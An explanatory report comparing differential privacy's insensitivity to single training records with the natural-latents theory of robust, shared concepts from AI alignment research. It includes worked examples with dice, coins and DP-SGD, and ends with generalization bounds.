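# Differential privacy's insensitivity to single records and the robustness of learned concepts

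## What does it mean for learning not to depend on any one record?

An algorithm satisfies differential privacy (DP) if changing any one record in its data barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced this condition in 2006 so that the holder of a sensitive database could publish facts about a population without exposing the individuals in it. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry et al., 2017), the journal version of that work, mentions early uses, including a public mapping tool of the US Census Bureau and the collection of usage data from web browsers. Machine learning researchers have since built the condition into the training of neural networks.

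The condition is also of interest apart from privacy. If a learner's result survives a change to any one example, the learner has relied on something that many examples share, or has ignored the examples altogether. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, similarly want a good concept to stay the same when any one observation is removed. It is an open question how closely this requirement matches that of DP, and whether a network trained under DP learns concepts that people share and that are hard to exploit.

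A record is one unit of training data. It may be an image, a sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) or everything that one person contributed. What a guarantee means depends on which of these the designer chose. Single-record insensitivity means that changing any one record barely changes what is learned. This property has several formal versions, and differential privacy is a particularly strict one.

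### Learners that follow one record

The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple learner that does depend on single records. To label a new image, it finds the most similar image in the training data and copies its label. Changing the label on that one training image changes the answer, however many other images the training set holds. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) points out that this dependence is slight on average, since removing one of m training records changes the answer at a random new point with probability at most 1/m. In the worst case, though, a single record determines the answer, and the paper finds that the rule has no guarantee for this case beyond the trivial one.

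Dwork and colleagues' 2006 conference text describes a more blatant case, a procedure that picks one of n rows at random and publishes it. Every output exposes somebody, but changing a given row affects the output with probability only 1/n, so a measure based on differences in probability would rate the procedure as very safe for large n. The ratio of probabilities gives a better warning. If row 17 changes, the probability of the output "row 17, old value" falls from 1/n to zero, and no finite factor bounds the ratio between them.

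### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. Some authors take this to mean that one dataset has an extra record, others that one record has a different value. The choice matters little, since replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, which at most doubles ε. A randomized algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

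Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the algorithm's own random choices and require no assumption about where the data came from. When M is a training procedure, its output is the whole trained model, and S can be any property of a model, such as "labels this photograph as a cat".

Suppose that 10% of training runs on D′ produce a model with that property, and ignore δ for now. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so at most 11.1% of runs on D can produce it. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.72 and the limit is 27%. At ε = 8, the factor is 2,981, and one record could in principle raise the share from 10% to almost 100%. A guarantee at ε = 8 excludes rather little, but it is an upper bound, and a learner may depend on single records much less than its ε allows.

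The number δ is roughly the probability that the ε guarantee fails. OpenDP's *lecture 7 composition*, from a Harvard course on the subject, shows that publishing a random row from a dataset of n rows satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ should be far below 1/n. The lecture also interprets the definition in terms of an attacker who tries to tell whether a certain record was in the data. The attacker's rate of correct detections is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. With a false alarm rate of 1% and ε = 1, the attacker detects at most 2.7% of the records that were in the data, ignoring δ.

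Learning with differential privacy requires randomness, because a deterministic algorithm can satisfy the definition with a finite ε and δ = 0 only by ignoring its data. If two datasets led to different outputs, one could turn the first dataset into the second by changing one record at a time, and at some step an output would go from certain to impossible, which the definition forbids.

### A count of sixes

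Suppose someone rolls a die 1,000 times and wants to publish the number of sixes. Changing one roll changes the count by at most one. Dwork and colleagues call this largest possible change the sensitivity of the calculation, and their basic method adds random noise in proportion to it. For a count, the noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose density at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|).

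Suppose the true count is 170 in one dataset and 169 in its neighbour. The density of a published value t is proportional to e^(−ε|t − 170|) in the first case and e^(−ε|t − 169|) in the second. The distances |t − 170| and |t − 169| differ by at most one, so the two densities differ by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever t is. Integrating these densities over any set of values gives the definition with δ = 0.

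The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 rolls at ε = 1. A fair die gives about 167 sixes in 1,000 rolls, with a standard deviation of about 12 from chance alone. The added noise is small by comparison, and a die loaded to show a six a quarter of the time would still stand out clearly.

By contrast, an observer who wants to know one particular roll remains uncertain at ε = 1, even if they already know the other 999. Before publication, the chance that the roll is a six is one in six, or about 17%. After publication at ε = 1, Bayes' rule puts it between 7% and 35%. At ε = 0.1 the range narrows to between 15% and 18%, but the noise grows to 14 rolls. At ε = 8 the noise shrinks to less than a fifth of a roll, and the observer can become 99.8% sure that the roll is a six.

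Algorithms with the same ε can differ in accuracy. In randomized response, an older survey technique, each respondent flips their answer with a certain probability before submitting it. For the same 1,000 rolls at ε = 1, randomized response gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 30, compared with 1.4 for the noisy count.

DP also allows general facts about a population to be revealed, including facts that bear on an individual. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, a known smoker. A private study may reveal that smoking goes with lung disease, and anyone can then conclude that Alice is at higher risk. They would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had stayed out of the study. This feature makes DP attractive as a condition on concepts, because it allows learning a pattern that many records support but not the details of one record.

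### Later use, repeated use and groups

Anything computed from the output of a DP algorithm, without going back to the data, satisfies DP with the same ε and δ. This post-processing property holds because any event in the later computation corresponds to some set of outputs of the original algorithm, and the definition of DP already covers every such set. So if a network is trained with DP, its predictions, its internal activations on a new image and the results of any later analysis of its weights all have the same guarantee.

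Repeated use of the data weakens the privacy guarantee, but the composition property limits by how much. If several DP algorithms run on the same records, their joint output satisfies DP with the sum of their ε values. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 together satisfy DP with ε = 1, even if the analyst chooses each calculation after seeing the earlier results. The property also covers releases by separate organisations. If two hospitals each publish an analysis at ε, patients who attended both have a guarantee of 2ε.

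Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records that change together. Two datasets that differ in k records are k single-record changes apart. Each change alters the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε, so k changes alter it by at most a factor of e^(kε), and the ε for one record becomes kε for k records. With ε = 1, eight records changed together have only the weak guarantee of ε = 8. The δ term grows faster, up to k·e^(kε)·δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 0.007 for five records and more than 1 for ten, and a δ above 1 guarantees nothing.

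The algorithm needs this weakening to be useful. Changing at most n records can turn any dataset of n records into any other. If nε were close to zero, every dataset would give practically the same output, and the algorithm could learn almost nothing. So a useful algorithm's ε cannot be much smaller than 1/n.

### One step of private training

Noise is easy to calibrate for a count, because it is clear how far one record can move it. Nobody has a comparably tight bound on how far one record can move the final weights of a neural network, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) therefore controls the influence of each record during training. Its method, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which moves a network's weights in many small steps, each calculated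 to reduce the error on a random group of examples. DP-SGD remains the standard method, and *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) calls it canonical.

Each step of DP-SGD begins with a random sample of the training data. For each sampled record, the algorithm computes a separate gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in the weights based on that record alone. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient, but DP-SGD needs the individual ones because it limits the length of each to a fixed number C. It scales any gradient longer than C down to length C, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter ones unchanged. An unusual or mislabelled image whose gradient is 25 times as long as C therefore contributes no more to the step than an image whose gradient has length C.

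The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the total. It divides the result by the intended sample size and moves the weights in the direction opposite to the result.

Some numbers show what the noise hides. Let the training set hold 60,000 images, let each step sample about 600 of them, and take C = 1 and σ = 4. If only one image calls for a change in some direction, its contribution is at most 1 against noise of 4. If all 600 call for the same change at full length, their sum is 600 against the same noise of 4. A single image can of course recur. Over 10,000 steps it appears in about 100, so if it always pushes the same way its contributions add up to at most 100. The noise, being independent from step to step, grows only with the square root of the number of steps and reaches 400. (This assumes steps of equal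 size, and it is a rough picture, not a proof.)

The proof has to account for all the steps together. Adding up the ε of each step gives a total far higher than necessary, because the noise makes the output look more like the product of D in some steps and more like the product of D′ in others. Abadi and colleagues work with the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under D and under D′. Their moments accountant bounds the moments of this random quantity on a logarithmic scale, adds the bounds over the steps, and converts the total into an ε for the chosen δ.

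For σ = 4, samples of 1% of the data, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. The best general composition theorem available at the time gives 9.34 for the same training run. The corresponding values of e^ε are about 3.5 and over 11,000. When two papers report different values of ε, some of the difference may come from how they calculated it.

In these experiments, a record is one image with its label. A person who contributed 20 images gets the group guarantee for 20 records.

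### Uniform stability and the generalization gap

Learning theorists studied a related property, stability, before DP existed. Its definition uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong a learned model is on a given example. In Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition, a learner has uniform stability β if removing any one record from any training set changes the loss on any example, old or new, by at most β. Replacing a record then changes the loss by at most 2β. For learners that use randomness, later authors compare the expected loss. Learning theorists wanted a small β because it limits the generalization gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on new data from the same distribution.

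Uniform stability does not require randomness. One of their examples is least-squares regression with a penalty λ on large solutions. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the targets lie between 0 and 1, β is at most 2/(λm) for m records, which comes to 0.02 for λ = 0.1 and 1,000 records. The same data always give the same solution, so this learner does not satisfy DP.

The implication does hold the other way. An expected loss is an average over the models that training might produce, and under DP, changing one record barely changes those models' probabilities. For a loss between 0 and 1, *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) proves that replacing a record changes the expected loss by at most e^ε − 1. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound as e^ε − 1 + δ when δ is included.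 Without δ, the bound is about 0.105 at ε = 0.1 and 1.72 at ε = 1. The second value is too large to constrain a loss that cannot exceed 1, but a tighter calculation lowers it to 0.63.

Uniform stability and DP both cover every pair of neighbouring datasets, whereas weaker notions of stability only average over the datasets that are likely to occur. DP is stronger than uniform stability because it limits changes in the whole distribution of outputs, not only in the expected loss. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) gives an extreme example. Suppose every model has the same constant loss, and a learner returns one model on D and a completely different one on D′. The learner has perfect uniform stability because the loss never changes, but it violates DP. A procedure that publishes a random row is also very stable in this sense, because replacing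 one row changes the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1 by at most 1/n. It still reveals somebody's record every time.

This difference matters for concepts because two networks can give the same answers, and so have the same loss on every input, while computing those answers from different internal variables. Uniform stability does not limit differences in these variables. DP limits how much one record can affect the probability of any arrangement of the weights, because the set S in the definition can describe any such arrangement. Two private training runs on identical data can still end with different internal variables, because their noise differs.

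This comparison also holds when the records are not about people. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) calls differential privacy "max-KL stability", on the grounds that stable algorithms are desirable even when privacy is not a concern.

### Five things "robust" may mean

In learning theory, a concept is a rule that sorts inputs, such as a function that labels every image as "car" or "not car". In the alignment literature, it is more often an internal variable that summarizes what many observations have in common. Either kind can be called robust, but insensitivity to single records does not guarantee other kinds of robustness.

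An early result in the theory of private learning shows that privacy and tolerance of noise are different kinds of robustness. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues note in *What Can We Learn Privately?* that learning privately and learning from noisy examples look alike, since both require algorithms that withstand small variations in the data. But the two differ on parity, the rule that reports whether an odd number of certain bits in the input are ones. Statistical query learners, a family designed to capture tolerance of noise, provably need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the input to learn parity, but Kasiviswanathan and colleagues constructed an efficient parity learner that satisfies DP. It is therefore safer to test each kind of robustness separately.

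A concept may be robust in the sense that it holds for new data. The test is to compare performance on fresh examples from the same distribution with performance on the training set.

A robust concept may also be one that other learners reach. To test this, one can train a second learner on a separate sample and check whether it learns the same rule, or an internal variable that carries the same information. Good performance by both learners is not enough, since they may perform well for different reasons.

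Even if many learners agree on a concept, people may not share it. In an illustration by Ding and colleagues, the wheel is the feature that identifies a car and the background is noise. But if nearly every car in a training set stood on a road, the road would predict the label too, and a thousand learners might agree on it. To check whether a model shares people's concept, one has to test it on pictures that separate cars from roads, such as cars indoors and empty roads, and compare its answers with people's.

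Another kind of robustness concerns altered inputs. The training data stay the same, but someone changes the image given to the trained model, perhaps by amounts too small for a person to notice. The test is a deliberate search for small changes that alter the model's answer. The definition of DP concerns changes to the training set, so it does not directly address altered inputs.

Finally, a concept may be robust to planted data. Researchers can test this by inserting records chosen to mislead, retraining, and measuring how far the model's behaviour shifts. Boudou and colleagues study distributed training in which some participants may send arbitrary updates, and they treat resistance to those updates as a separate requirement from privacy and generalization. For ordinary training sets, DP gives a formal starting point because its group guarantee covers k planted records with parameter kε,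 though the guarantee weakens with each record the attacker adds.

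## Why should a concept survive the loss of any one observation?

Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs could forget any one of them and still know what dogs are like. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make this stability part of a mathematical theory of concepts. They use "concept" in its alignment sense, to mean an internal variable. They ask when two agents that make the same predictions, such as a person and an AI system, can be sure that a concept in one has a counterpart in the other.

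### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. The bias of a die is an example, since people see only the rolls. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

Mediation means that the observations are independent given the latent. When a die's bias is unknown, earlier rolls help predict later ones, because a run of sixes suggests that the die is loaded. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the previous ones.

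Redundancy means that the observations repeat information about the latent, and it can be strong or weak. Λ denotes the latent, X_i one observation, and X_−i all the others. Under strong redundancy, any single observation is enough to work out the latent, so H(Λ | X_i), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X_i, is close to zero for every i. Under weak redundancy, any one observation can be dropped without losing information about the latent, so I(Λ; X_i | X_−i), the information that X_i adds about Λ once the others are known, is close to zero for every i.

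A gas at equilibrium in a closed container satisfies the strong condition. A thermometer in any small region gives practically the same temperature, and the detailed motions of molecules in well-separated regions are independent given that temperature. So temperature is a natural latent over the regions.

Dogs are a harder case because a single dog may have three legs, so one animal isn't enough to learn the general properties of dogs. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay on the same theory, therefore treats a random group of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as one observation. Any such group gives a decent estimate of what dogs are generally like, which restores strong redundancy. The essay also mentions treating each dog as an observation and requiring only weak redundancy, since the general properties hardly depend on any one dog. It calls this version cleaner but quantitatively weaker. Wentworth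 and Lorell likewise split 1,000 die rolls into two halves, because their bound on the error grows with the number of observations.

Some observations have no natural latent. Three flips of a coin of unknown bias are independent given the bias, but one flip is too little to estimate the bias. Strong redundancy would need a variable that the first flip determines. Such a variable can hold at most one bit and would have to be equivalent to the first flip, which the other two flips do not determine. With 1,000 flips split into two halves, each half is enough to estimate the bias well, so the bias is a natural latent to a good approximation.

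### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem connects the two conditions. If Λ mediates between two observations, X₁ and X₂, and either observation alone is enough to work out some other variable Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′.

In the exact case, the two observations are independent given Λ, so the value of Λ′ computed from X₁ must be independent of the value computed from X₂. But these are always the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So each value of Λ determines the value of Λ′.

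The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately. Knowing Λ then leaves an uncertainty about Λ′ of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (whichever of heads or tails came up more often), and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The two medians nearly always match unless the bias is close to one half, so the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first median. Because the flips are exactly independent given the bias, the mediation error is zero, and by the theorem the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

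A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant variable, because it contains every other one. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents. A system with limited memory should keep the smallest summary that still supports prediction, and a system that must withstand errors in individual inputs should rely on what those inputs have in common. The theorem does not prove these expectations about how minds develop.

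### Translation between two agents

The 2025 result on translation concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observations and agree on how to divide them into X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but their models may otherwise differ completely. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

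Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. A natural latent is redundant, so by the central theorem Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, the guarantee must hold even if Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent, which is allowed because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is strong redundancy. An approximate version also holds.

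The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks. Each latent determines the other only if both are natural. The assumptions are also hard for real learners to meet. Two networks trained on different samples make only roughly the same predictions, and a network's internal variables need not account for all the dependence between observations. Even when the theorem applies, it proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents.

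### Learning a word from a few examples

The way people learn words provides an informal argument that their concepts have this stability. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* notes that a one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to divide them into dogs and everything else. Picking out an arbitrary one of these divisions would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled images, yet people usually grasp what someone means by "dog" after one to five. The essay concludes that people do nearly all the work of forming the concept before they hear the word, by noticing patterns in the world that other people notice too.

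Different people have met different dogs, so the word "dog" can mean the same to everyone only if any large and typical collection of dogs would reveal its meaning. This is roughly the redundancy condition. The essay adds that a useful word should carry as much information as redundancy allows, which leads to the natural latent if one exists.

One commenter gave a more ordinary explanation for how quickly people learn words. A person who learns "dog" from a few examples already has concepts of objects, animals, heads, eyes and legs, and needs to attend only to a few differences from other mammals, such as size and ear shape. This fits the claim that the concept mostly precedes the word. It leaves open how people formed the earlier concepts, and the speed of word learning gives no direct evidence about that.

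Another objection was that the account is circular, because defining "dog" by the statistics of dogs requires already knowing which animals are dogs. The essay compares the problem to clustering. A clustering algorithm guesses which points belong together, computes each group's properties, reassigns the points and repeats until nothing changes. Membership and properties define each other, but only a few solutions are stable. The commenter replied that someone must still choose which features to compare, such as fur, bark or genome, and that this choice seems to need the concept. Those defending the essay conceded that the choice of features is a separate matter, but hoped that most reasonable choices give the same clusters.

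The pattern that people noticed beforehand may survive the loss of any one observation, but the argument does not extend to the step that attaches the word to it. If a parent points once and says "dog", replacing that animal with a cat changes what the child learns.

A differentially private learner could acquire the concept behind a word from thousands of records, but it could not learn the word itself from a few examples, as a child does. Suppose experience has narrowed a new word down to 1,000 candidate concepts, and a learner must choose among them with ε = 1 for each labelled example and δ = 0. Replacing k examples changes the probability of any choice by at most a factor of e^k. With uninformative examples, the learner is right one time in 1,000 on average, so with informative ones its average chance of success is at most 0.3% after one example and 15% after five.

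### The missing roll

Whether a summary passes the weak condition can depend on unimportant digits. Suppose someone rolls a die 1,000 times and summarizes the results by the exact frequency of each face. A second person who has this summary and 999 of the rolls can work out the missing roll by counting the faces in those 999 and finding the face that is one short of its total in the summary.

So the exact frequencies fail weak redundancy, because they contain information about the last roll that the other 999 rolls lack. They also fail mediation, because someone who knows the exact frequencies can still use the other rolls to predict any one roll with certainty.

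Reporting a single bias drawn at random from the posterior, instead of the observed frequencies, repairs both failures. The posterior is the distribution over the die's possible biases that Bayes' rule produces from the rolls. For a roughly fair die, the drawn probability of a six has a standard deviation of about 0.012, equivalent to 12 rolls in 1,000. The missing roll moves the centre of the distribution by the equivalent of only about one roll, so the randomness of the draw hides it. Mediation also holds exactly, because in the Bayesian model the drawn bias is related to the rolls in the same way as the true bias, and the rolls are independent given the true bias.

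Differential privacy also guards against this attack, in which the observer already knows every record but one. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, call this the strong adversary assumption. Noise is the remedy in both cases, but the noise in a draw from the posterior comes from the statistician's uncertainty about the bias.

### Sampling from the posterior as a private mechanism

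Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013) found in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* that ordinary Bayesian inference can protect data without modification, under certain conditions on the prior or the family of models, if the statistician answers questions using samples from the posterior. Statisticians normally report the single best answer instead, but that answer is deterministic and so cannot satisfy differential privacy.

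The effect of one observation is easy to compute for a coin. Suppose that all biases are equally likely at first, and that 1,000 flips give 500 heads. The posterior is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.0158. Changing one head to a tail moves the centre by 0.001, or about 0.06 standard deviations. The total variation distance between the two posteriors is about 0.025, so no event's probability changes by more than about 2.5 percentage points. Someone who knows the other 999 flips would learn only about 0.0007 bits about the missing flip from a bias sampled from the posterior, but would learn the full one bit from the exact number of heads.

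By this measure the sample is very insensitive to a single flip, but its worst-case ε is infinite. At a bias of θ, the ratio between the two posterior densities is about θ/(1 − θ). This ratio stays between 0.88 and 1.14 within two standard deviations of the centre, reaches about 1,000 at θ = 0.999, and grows without limit as θ approaches 1. A fair coin's posterior would practically never produce a sample that extreme, but when δ is zero the definition of DP covers every possible output, however improbable.

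A positive δ can allow for improbable outputs on this dataset, but the guarantee must hold for all datasets. If all 1,000 flips are tails, the sampled bias has a 9.5% chance of falling below 0.0001. Changing one tail to a head lowers that chance to 0.5%. Even at ε = 1, this event alone requires a δ of at least 0.08, when δ should be far below 0.001. The large change in the posterior is appropriate because the first head in a long run of tails carries a lot of information.

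Excluding extreme biases in advance can make ε finite. Wang, Fienberg and Smola prove in *Privacy for Free* (2015) that a single posterior sample satisfies DP with ε = 4B if no record's log-probability exceeds B in absolute value. For a bias between 0.1 and 0.9, B is ln 10, so ε ≈ 9.2. *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* (2016) gives a sharper bound of 2C, where C is the largest difference between the log-probabilities of two records under the same model. Replacing a record changes the likelihood of any bias by at most a factor of e^C, and the posterior's normalizing constant by at most another factor of e^C. For the coin, C is ln 9, so ε is at most 2 ln 9, or about 4.4.

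This bound allows a probability to change by a factor of 81, whether there are ten flips or a million. More data makes each flip matter less to a typical sample, but does not improve the worst case. With 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the most revealing samples lie at 0.1 and 0.9, about 25 standard deviations from the centre. With a dataset of only tails, the change can come close to the full factor of 81.

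The noisy count from the previous section gives a stronger privacy guarantee with less noise. It achieves ε = 1 with noise of about 1.4 flips, while the posterior sample has noise of about 16 flips and guarantees only ε = 4.4. The posterior density falls off much faster in the tails than the Laplace density does, so one flip can change it there by a much larger factor.

Strengthening the guarantee makes the answer less precise. The 2016 paper treats posterior sampling as one setting of a more general procedure that gives the data less weight at lower values of ε. For a bias between 0.1 and 0.9, achieving ε = 1 means counting 1,000 flips as about 228, which roughly doubles the standard deviation of the sampled bias, to 0.033.

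Dimitrakakis and colleagues also note that releasing more samples gives more accurate answers but weakens the protection by leaking more information. The average of 1,000 independent samples would have a standard deviation of 0.0005, or half a flip, and would nearly reveal the exact count again. Their mechanism therefore draws one set of samples and answers all later questions from it.

### How far the analogy goes

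No published work appears to connect natural latents with differential privacy, so the comparison here is this report's own. It is based on a result by Cuff and Yu, who describe differential privacy in terms of I(X_i; Y | X_−i), the information that an algorithm's output Y gives about one record to someone who knows the others. They take the largest value of this quantity over all records and all probability distributions for the data. Replacing Y with the latent Λ gives I(X_i; Λ | X_−i), which is exactly the error in the weak redundancy condition.

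Cuff and Yu prove that an algorithm with a given ε and δ = 0 keeps this information below a limit that shrinks as ε does. Their tightest bound gives 0.007 bits at ε = 0.1, 0.67 bits at ε = 1 and 11.5 bits at ε = 8. The last limit is no constraint on a record that holds one coin flip. Conversely, a small limit on the information implies DP with small ε and δ. The two guarantees are equivalent if the records or the outputs can take only finitely many values. So a strongly private output satisfies weak redundancy, whatever process produced the data.

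Conversely, redundancy does not imply DP, because redundancy is a property of a variable under one distribution, while DP is a property of an algorithm on every dataset. Consider an algorithm that reads the temperature of a gas from region 1 only. At equilibrium every region has the same temperature, so any region is enough to work out the output, and strong redundancy holds. But if someone heats region 1 alone, the output changes completely, just as it could if someone planted a false record. This case has practically no probability under the equilibrium distribution, so it doesn't affect redundancy. DP must hold in this case too, and the algorithm violates it.

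Averaging can hide a failure even on ordinary data. Suppose someone publishes the percentage of heads in 1,000 flips, rounded to a whole number, and an observer knows 999 of the flips. In about nine cases out of ten, the remaining flip does not affect the rounded figure. In the other case, it decides which way the figure rounds, and the observer learns it for certain. The average leak is at most about 0.1 bits, so the rounded figure is approximately redundant. But because the figure is deterministic and one flip can change it, it does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε with δ = 0.

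Natural latents can do without noise, unlike private algorithms. A bias drawn from the posterior has random digits that no observation can predict, so it fails the strict requirement that each observation determine the latent. The essay *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* set out to show that if two observations have an approximate natural latent that involves randomness, they also have one that each of them nearly determines. The original argument contained an invalid step, but a new proof followed in August 2026.

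The largest gap in the analogy is mediation, the requirement that a concept account for the dependence between observations. An algorithm that always outputs the word "dog" satisfies DP with ε = 0 and is perfectly redundant, but conditioning on its output leaves the dependence between the 1,000 flips exactly as it was. DP limits how much a learner's output can depend on each record, but doesn't require it to depend on the records at all. If a private learner finds a variable that mediates between observations, the reason must lie in its training objective, architecture or data.

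Cuff and Yu warn that DP limits only what an output adds for someone who already knows the other records. If the records are correlated, as in a social network, an observer who knows less to begin with may learn a great deal about one person. This is a weakness for privacy, but concepts need to carry such information about individual observations. For example, the temperature of a gas carries much information about each region, but almost none beyond what the other regions already give.

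Surviving the loss of one observation is also a much weaker property than agreement between people who have seen different things. With 1,000 coin flips, losing one removes about 0.0007 bits of information about the bias, and losing 500 removes half a bit. Even the larger loss is mild here, raising the standard deviation of the estimate only from 0.016 to 0.022. In general, though, small effects add up, much as the differential privacy bound grows from ε for one record to kε for k records. Agreement across entirely separate samples is closer to what learning theorists call replicability, which requires a learner to give the identical output with high probability when run on two fresh samples with the same internal randomness.

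### Insensitive functions and the dispute over parity

*Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, another proposal from the natural latents programme, starts from functions rather than latents. It considers a box of gas whose molecules collide like billiard balls. The motion is chaotic, so predicting further ahead requires more digits of the starting positions. No instrument measures those digits, so after a while almost every prediction is worthless, except those of conserved quantities such as energy. Even a superintelligent observer would have to describe the gas by its energy, so the essay suggests that shared concepts come from quantities that do not depend on unknown details.

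The essay supports this with a calculation about a function that turns a million input bits into one output bit, with each output chosen by a coin toss. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the inputs is left with 2^50 possible cases, almost exactly half of which give a 1. That person has less than a thousandth of a trillionth of a bit of information about the output. Nearly all functions behave like this. Functions that remain predictable when a few inputs are missing are rare, and the essay notes that weighted votes are among the least sensitive to missing inputs. If people and machines always lack some inputs, they can use only these rare functions, which would explain why they arrive at the same ones.

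The essay does not define insensitivity, and the comments show why a definition matters. One commenter proposed deriving insensitive quantities from symmetries, since symmetries give rise to conserved quantities in physics. Another gave the counterexample of a long string of random bits in which the laws of physics flip an even number of bits at each step. The string's parity, meaning whether it has an odd number of ones, is then conserved, just as energy is. But someone who knows all the bits except one knows nothing about the parity, so parity fails even weak redundancy. It also fails mediation, because the parity and all but one of the bits together reveal the last bit.

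The first commenter was not persuaded, and the exchange ended without agreement. The commenter argued that parity seemed to play the same role as energy, because knowing it rules out half of all future strings, and that a natural concept need not be a natural latent anyway.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as an observation, a choice that matters as much here as the choice of record does in differential privacy. The objector treated the individual bits at one moment as the observations, which makes parity a very poor latent. But parity is a natural latent if the two observations are the whole string now and the whole string much later. Each string alone gives the parity, and after enough steps the later string is equally likely to be any string with the right parity, so the two are practically independent given the parity.

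DP treats the parity of a dataset as the objector did. If each record is one bit, changing any record reverses the parity, and an algorithm with ε = 1 and δ = 0 can report it correctly at most 73% of the time in the worst case. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues constructed an efficient private learner for parity, which is consistent with this limit because each of its records is a labelled example, and it learns which bits of an input the rule counts. Thousands of examples can support the same rule, so the learner need not depend on any one of them. The learned rule is still as sensitive as a function can be to the bits it counts, since flipping any one of them reverses its answer.

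## Does what is learned this way hold for new data?

A learner whose output barely changes with any one record cannot have memorized that record's peculiarities. It should therefore have a small generalization gap, meaning that it does about as well on new examples as on its training data. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, call this observation folklore and credit it to Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy. The proof takes only a few lines.

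### Swapping one record

A model is trained on n records drawn independently from the same distribution, and z′ is one more independent draw from that distribution. The model's loss on any record lies between 0 and 1. The expected training loss is its loss on one training record, z, averaged over all possible records and the randomness of training. The expected loss on new data is its loss on z′, averaged in the same way.

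We can train a second model with z′ in place of z in the training set and measure its loss on z. For this model z is a new record, just as z′ was for the first. All n + 1 records come from one distribution, so swapping two of them changes no probabilities, a property called exchangeability. The second model's expected loss on z therefore equals the first model's expected loss on z′.

The generalization gap is thus the difference between two models' expected losses on the same record, z. The two training sets are neighbours because they differ only in whether they contain z or z′. The total variation distance between the two distributions of models is the largest difference in the probability of any event. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than this distance, so the gap is at most this large.

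DP limits the distance. Let p be the probability of some event on one dataset and q its probability on the neighbour, with p the larger, and let d = p − q. If δ = 0, the definition of DP requires p ≤ e^ε · q and, for the opposite event, 1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p). Adding the two inequalities gives 1 + d ≤ e^ε · (1 − d), and so

d ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove this bound, with an extra 2δ in the numerator when δ is positive, and show that no smaller bound on the distance is possible. Randomized response reaches the bound. At ε = 1, changing a respondent's true answer from "no" to "yes" raises the probability of a reported "yes" from 27% to 73%, a difference of 0.46.

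| ε | Older bound, e^ε − 1 | Bound from the distance, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.9993 |

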